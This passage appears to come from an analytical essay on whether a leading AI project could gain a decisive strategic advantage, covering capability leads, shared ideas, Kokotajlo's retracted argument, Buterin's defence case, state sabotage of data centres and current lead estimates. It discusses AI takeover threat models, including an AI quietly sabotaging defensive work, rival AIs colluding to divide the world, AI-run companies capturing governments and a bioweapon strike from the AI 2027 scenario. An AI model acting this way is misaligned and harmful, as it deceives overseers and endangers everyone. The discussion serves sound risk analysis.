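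Leads can become more valuable without an intelligence explosion. If AI made all research ten times faster without changing the shape of the progress curve, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-month lead is currently worth about 3.5 points. At ten times the speed, it would be worth about 35 points, roughly twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

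### Ceilings and shared ideas

The ratio of 8,200 also assumes that the leader's capability can grow that much. Suppose it doubles every week but reaches a ceiling after 10 weeks, at about a thousand times its starting level. The rival starts doubling in week 13 and reaches the same ceiling in week 23. The leader is about a thousand times as capable as its rival for three weeks, and then its advantage halves every week until it is gone.

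A ceiling makes an otherwise permanent advantage temporary, lasting about as long as the original lead. This matters most if the ceiling comes from something both projects share. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several such limits, including the kind of chips available, the kind of neural network everyone uses and the lack of training data about parts of the world that people seldom write about. Two companies with similar methods would probably meet the same limits. The leader could still win if it used its three-week lead well, or if it found a way past the ceiling before its rival reached it.

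Robin Hanson objects to the idea of a single winner because, he argues, improvements rarely stay where someone makes them. Throughout his debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that an economy improves through a huge number of small innovations, which firms buy, imitate and build on. A project that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up income and the benefit of other people's work. In "Shared AI Wins", one of his closing essays in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he adds that competing AI projects should converge on compatible designs, because systems that can exchange what they have learned will beat those that can't.

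Events since 2008 have partly supported his view. Most leading models share one basic design, researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, and companies learn a great deal from products they can use but not inspect. But a company's most valuable asset is its trained weights, which it doesn't trade with rivals.

In the table's exponential case, the leader is 13 weekly doublings ahead of its rival, a ratio of 8,200. If 90% of each doubling came from discoveries that both could use immediately, the rival would be only 1.3 doublings behind, and the ratio would fall to 2.5. If 70% did, the ratio would be 15. Whether an intelligence explosion produces one winner therefore depends heavily on how much of the progress stays inside one company.

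### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain the ability to take over the world even without very sudden progress. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread among many projects. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would gain this ability, whether or not it used it.

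Kokotajlo used Elo ratings, which rank chess players, to compare the war-making ability of states. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger side wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He said that several times since about 1720, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier, because new ships and aircraft had made the old ones useless. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and history runs 10 to 100 times faster in the future, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough for conquest.

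Next he had to explain how a project could get such a lead without innovating faster than everybody else put together. He argued that it could hoard discoveries. Each project can use every public discovery plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries. He expected secrets to last because spies and careless employees work at human speed. If serious leaks happen at random about once a year, the chance of avoiding one is about 5% over three years but 74% over 0.3 years. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one company.

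In his illustration, the lead narrows to six months, which he says would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. His own conversion gives 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach the 30 years he needs only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

A larger mistake led him to withdraw the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in calendar time. If a company has 12 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival makes one a month, the company is a year ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the same 12 discoveries put it only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 120 to stay a year ahead. A lead in calendar time therefore shrinks as progress speeds up, unless the leader's own secret work speeds up with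 everything else.

Kokotajlo compares two cars accelerating onto a motorway. If each accelerates under its own power, the car that entered three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, and the distance between them grows. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the gap in distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks dramatically. He concludes that, to the extent that progress is spread among many projects, there is a strong automatic force against a single winner.

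A reader asked whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas, which doesn't shrink, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, that would weaken the correction, but his original conclusion still wouldn't follow, because a lead of twelve secret discoveries that wasn't enough to take over the world before the speed-up would still be a lead of only twelve afterwards.

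Kokotajlo kept some of his view. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in such a fast world, and that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably win. He reported that Christiano agreed a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and doubted only that smaller bodies such as companies could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AIs, that came to dominate the United States government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war.

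His assumption about spies also looks weaker now. He expected people to do the spying, but a model that can break into a well-defended browser and operating system can steal secrets much faster than a person can, and so can the rival's model. A rival that stole the leader's weights would close the capability gap overnight, although it would run fewer copies if it had fewer chips. Theft by AI would also favour the company with the better hacking model, probably the leader. The rival might then be unable to steal from the leader, while the leader could read everything the rival was doing.

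### Why a capability ratio is not a power ratio

Being 8,200 times as capable on some measure does not mean being 8,200 times as powerful. In the Stockfish experiments, one doubling of search added 14 Elo points at the highest speed and about 335 near the lowest. A ratio of 8,200 is about thirteen doublings, which at 14 Elo points each would add 182, enough to take about 74% of the points in a match. A ratio of 1.7 is about three-quarters of a doubling, which near the lowest speed would add about 250 Elo points and take 81%, so the smaller ratio would give the larger advantage. Nobody knows which part of the chess curve would best describe war, persuasion or weapons design.

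A small budget also limits what a project can achieve through rapid self-improvement. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, participants considered the estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of total output. The team would have the equivalent of $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time. He said a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, and one with $50 billion to spend would need only a 200-fold gain to reach $10 trillion.

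One reply was that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world, since it could steal what others make or concentrate on beating the few institutions that matter. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to producing things than to fighting, so a company that grew rich very quickly was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's. He allowed that what is valuable could change suddenly. If AI research went from a minor activity to the most important one in the world, a company could go from holding 0.01% of the world's resources to holding 90%, but only if the change took everyone by surprise.

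Small forces have sometimes defeated much larger ones. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each arrived in the Americas with a few hundred Europeans and brought down an empire of millions. Kokotajlo has used both as examples, along with Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand soldiers and had taken a string of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Afonso's case is more telling because Portugal had no obvious economic or technological advantage over India, China or the Middle East, and disease did not account for his victories.

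The objection is that the conquistadors had a lot of help. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people, and about 98% of Cortés's army were local allies who wanted to overthrow the Aztecs. In Grace's discussion, Kokotajlo replies that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one side and is somehow in charge when the fighting stops. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a small force must outgun everyone else at once.

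The cases are less helpful on the question of rivals. Kokotajlo picked them because they succeeded, so they don't show how many similar expeditions failed. More importantly, the Aztec and Inca rulers had nothing close to Spain's ships, steel and gunpowder, whereas a leading AI company's rivals might be only three months behind. The great powers of 1910 are a better comparison for several companies with superhuman AI. Kokotajlo's own essay says that any one of those powers could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America "if not for the resistance that the other great powers would put up".

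The four-year American monopoly on nuclear weapons is an even closer parallel. Another participant in the discussion thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Someone answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so it would not have collapsed after losing a few cities and might have overrun the rest of Europe. A third participant suggested that the United States would have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of global rule and a 50% chance of destruction, but that an AI with ambitions for the whole universe might accept it. So a temporary monopoly could be more dangerous if an AI held it than it was when a democracy did, even if it gave the AI no more power.

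### Defenders who improve too

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several others, describes where an advantage of this kind could lead. In one of its endings, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 spreads a dozen quiet biological weapons through the world's major cities in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they are today, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

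He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which together would cut it by a factor of 18. That would stop measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, which spreads from each case to between 12 and 18 others when nobody is immune. He also thinks software security favours the defender in the long run, because developers with the same bug-finding AI as attackers could remove the flaws before release. And a person facing a superhuman persuader could use an AI almost as good to check the persuader's claims.

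Buterin accepts that a war fought with biological weapons would be extremely dangerous even with all these measures. But an imperfect defence can still be useful, because an AI that already had a comfortable position might not attack if it thought the attack had a good chance of partly failing.

Buterin says defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. He also says it requires that local authorities outside the leading AI's control run physical security, that the AI can't hack their defences all at once, and that it doesn't dominate what people read and hear so much that nobody tries to defend themselves. He concludes that it is risky to help one company or country win the race in the hope that its AI will be friendly, and that spreading AI more widely is safer than many people think, though he wouldn't speed up the most advanced models to achieve this.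 He calls his arguments speculative.

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with his comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that building one dominant AI should not be the only plan, and that a real takeover would probably be messier than the scenario's clean strike. But he thought a rival six months behind would lose, since the stronger AI could devise a strategy the defenders had not thought of or find a way to undermine them. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the intelligence explosion and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. However, he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months.

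Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, because rolling out large-scale physical infrastructure would take years. That slowness helps most against a takeover by robot armies, which the leader would also have to build. It helps less against a virus, because it delays the defenders, who need filters in millions of buildings, more than an attacker, who needs one laboratory.

Other replies doubted that the defences would exist. Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions that other AIs have encouraged, and why nobody had built it beforehand. Kokotajlo thought the leading companies might have merged with or crushed their competitors by the time defences mattered. In that case, the only systems able to design good defences would be the ones people needed defending against, and they could quietly do the work badly.

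Davidson suggested a test for whether an AI is withholding defensive ideas. Staff could ask the AI and human experts to each list the 50 most promising defensive projects, and be suspicious if the AI missed a brilliant idea that the experts had. Kokotajlo didn't think staff would act on the result. He said outside experts could also list sensible things OpenAI isn't doing, and people don't conclude from this that OpenAI is evil. The test would be more useful if another company's AI also made a list, but that AI would have to be nearly as good as the first and not on its side. Several commenters doubted the second condition. If rival AIs would rather divide the world between them than protect people, a small lead would not protect them.

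Buterin's argument shows that an intelligence explosion alone doesn't determine who wins, though it doesn't show that people would survive one. Anyone who thinks the explosion is decisive also has to argue either that the leader will be far ahead or that nobody close behind will be on our side.

### Sabotage between states

Governments that feared losing a race for advanced AI might sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would do this to any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They compare the situation to nuclear deterrence and call it "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state would start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then openly attack a data centre's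 power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. They argue that this threat would deter any state from trying for a monopoly.

The motive for acting first is plausible. Thezvi writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the paper concentrates on economic and military competition. If AI could do most work, a country's capacity to run it would matter to its economy as much as its labour force does now. AI might also provide decisive weapons, such as advanced drone swarms or cyberweapons. A government that expected a rival to have these within months would have a strong reason to act first.

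Deterrence depends on a clear signal, though, and an intelligence explosion might not give one. A missile launch is visible from space, but a company that let its AI take over its research would look much the same from outside as it did before. If capability doubled every week and a foreign intelligence agency took four weeks to notice and persuade its government, the system would become 16 times as capable in that time. The agency would also have to specify which act was forbidden. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, and no government is known to have treated that as a bid for dominance.

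Sabotage may not work for long either. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the ideas or the copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and a company that needed only a small part of its hardware could carry on at another site. A state that expected sabotage would hide its projects or put them underground, which would make the next crisis harder for rivals to assess. An attack on a major power's data centres could also start a war. These problems are serious if sabotage is meant to stop an intelligence explosion already under way, but less so if it is meant to make leaders nervous beforehand, when training runs are huge, slow and easy to find.

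Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly describe states deterring other states, while an AI with its own aims might have no loyalty to the state that hosted it. Their proposal still bears on whether rapid self-improvement is enough for a fast takeover, because the more clearly one project pulls ahead, the more enemies it acquires, including some with nuclear weapons.

### How large the leads are

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the top companies are close together. An Anthropic model had the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in July, and an OpenAI model had it in September. Both companies also seem to be automating AI research. In September, OpenAI announced its automated research intern and Anthropic reported that Claude was leading about a quarter of its research. These reports aren't directly comparable, and one company could be well ahead on something neither publishes.

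The lag between the best models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shows how quickly capabilities spread beyond the leading developers. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. That December, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023.

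These gaps are small by the standards of the atomic bomb, and they probably make the followers look closer than they are, because all three compare released models. If a leading company releases a model two months after finishing it, a follower three months behind the public model is really five months behind the leader. Followers can also train on the answers of a leader's public model, which takes fewer resources than discovering the same abilities. If the leader stopped releasing its best systems, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, followers would lose that help.

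Leads of this size give little advantage at current speeds. Even with METR's figure of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, a three-month lead equals less than six months of progress at the earlier pace. The shortest lead Kokotajlo considers sufficient, 0.3 years (nearly four months), is within the range of these estimates, but it assumes progress 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

If the gains began to compound, the leads would matter more, and so would anything that shortened them. Amodei proposes keeping each new model off work on its successors for 60 to 90 days. A company that did this alone would lose most or all of a three-month lead over a domestic rival. If every American company did it, their order would stay the same, but they would lose up to three months of a seven-month lead over China. Someone who thinks a large lead is what makes an intelligence explosion dangerous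 might welcome the smaller lead, but someone who trusts the leader more than its rivals would not.
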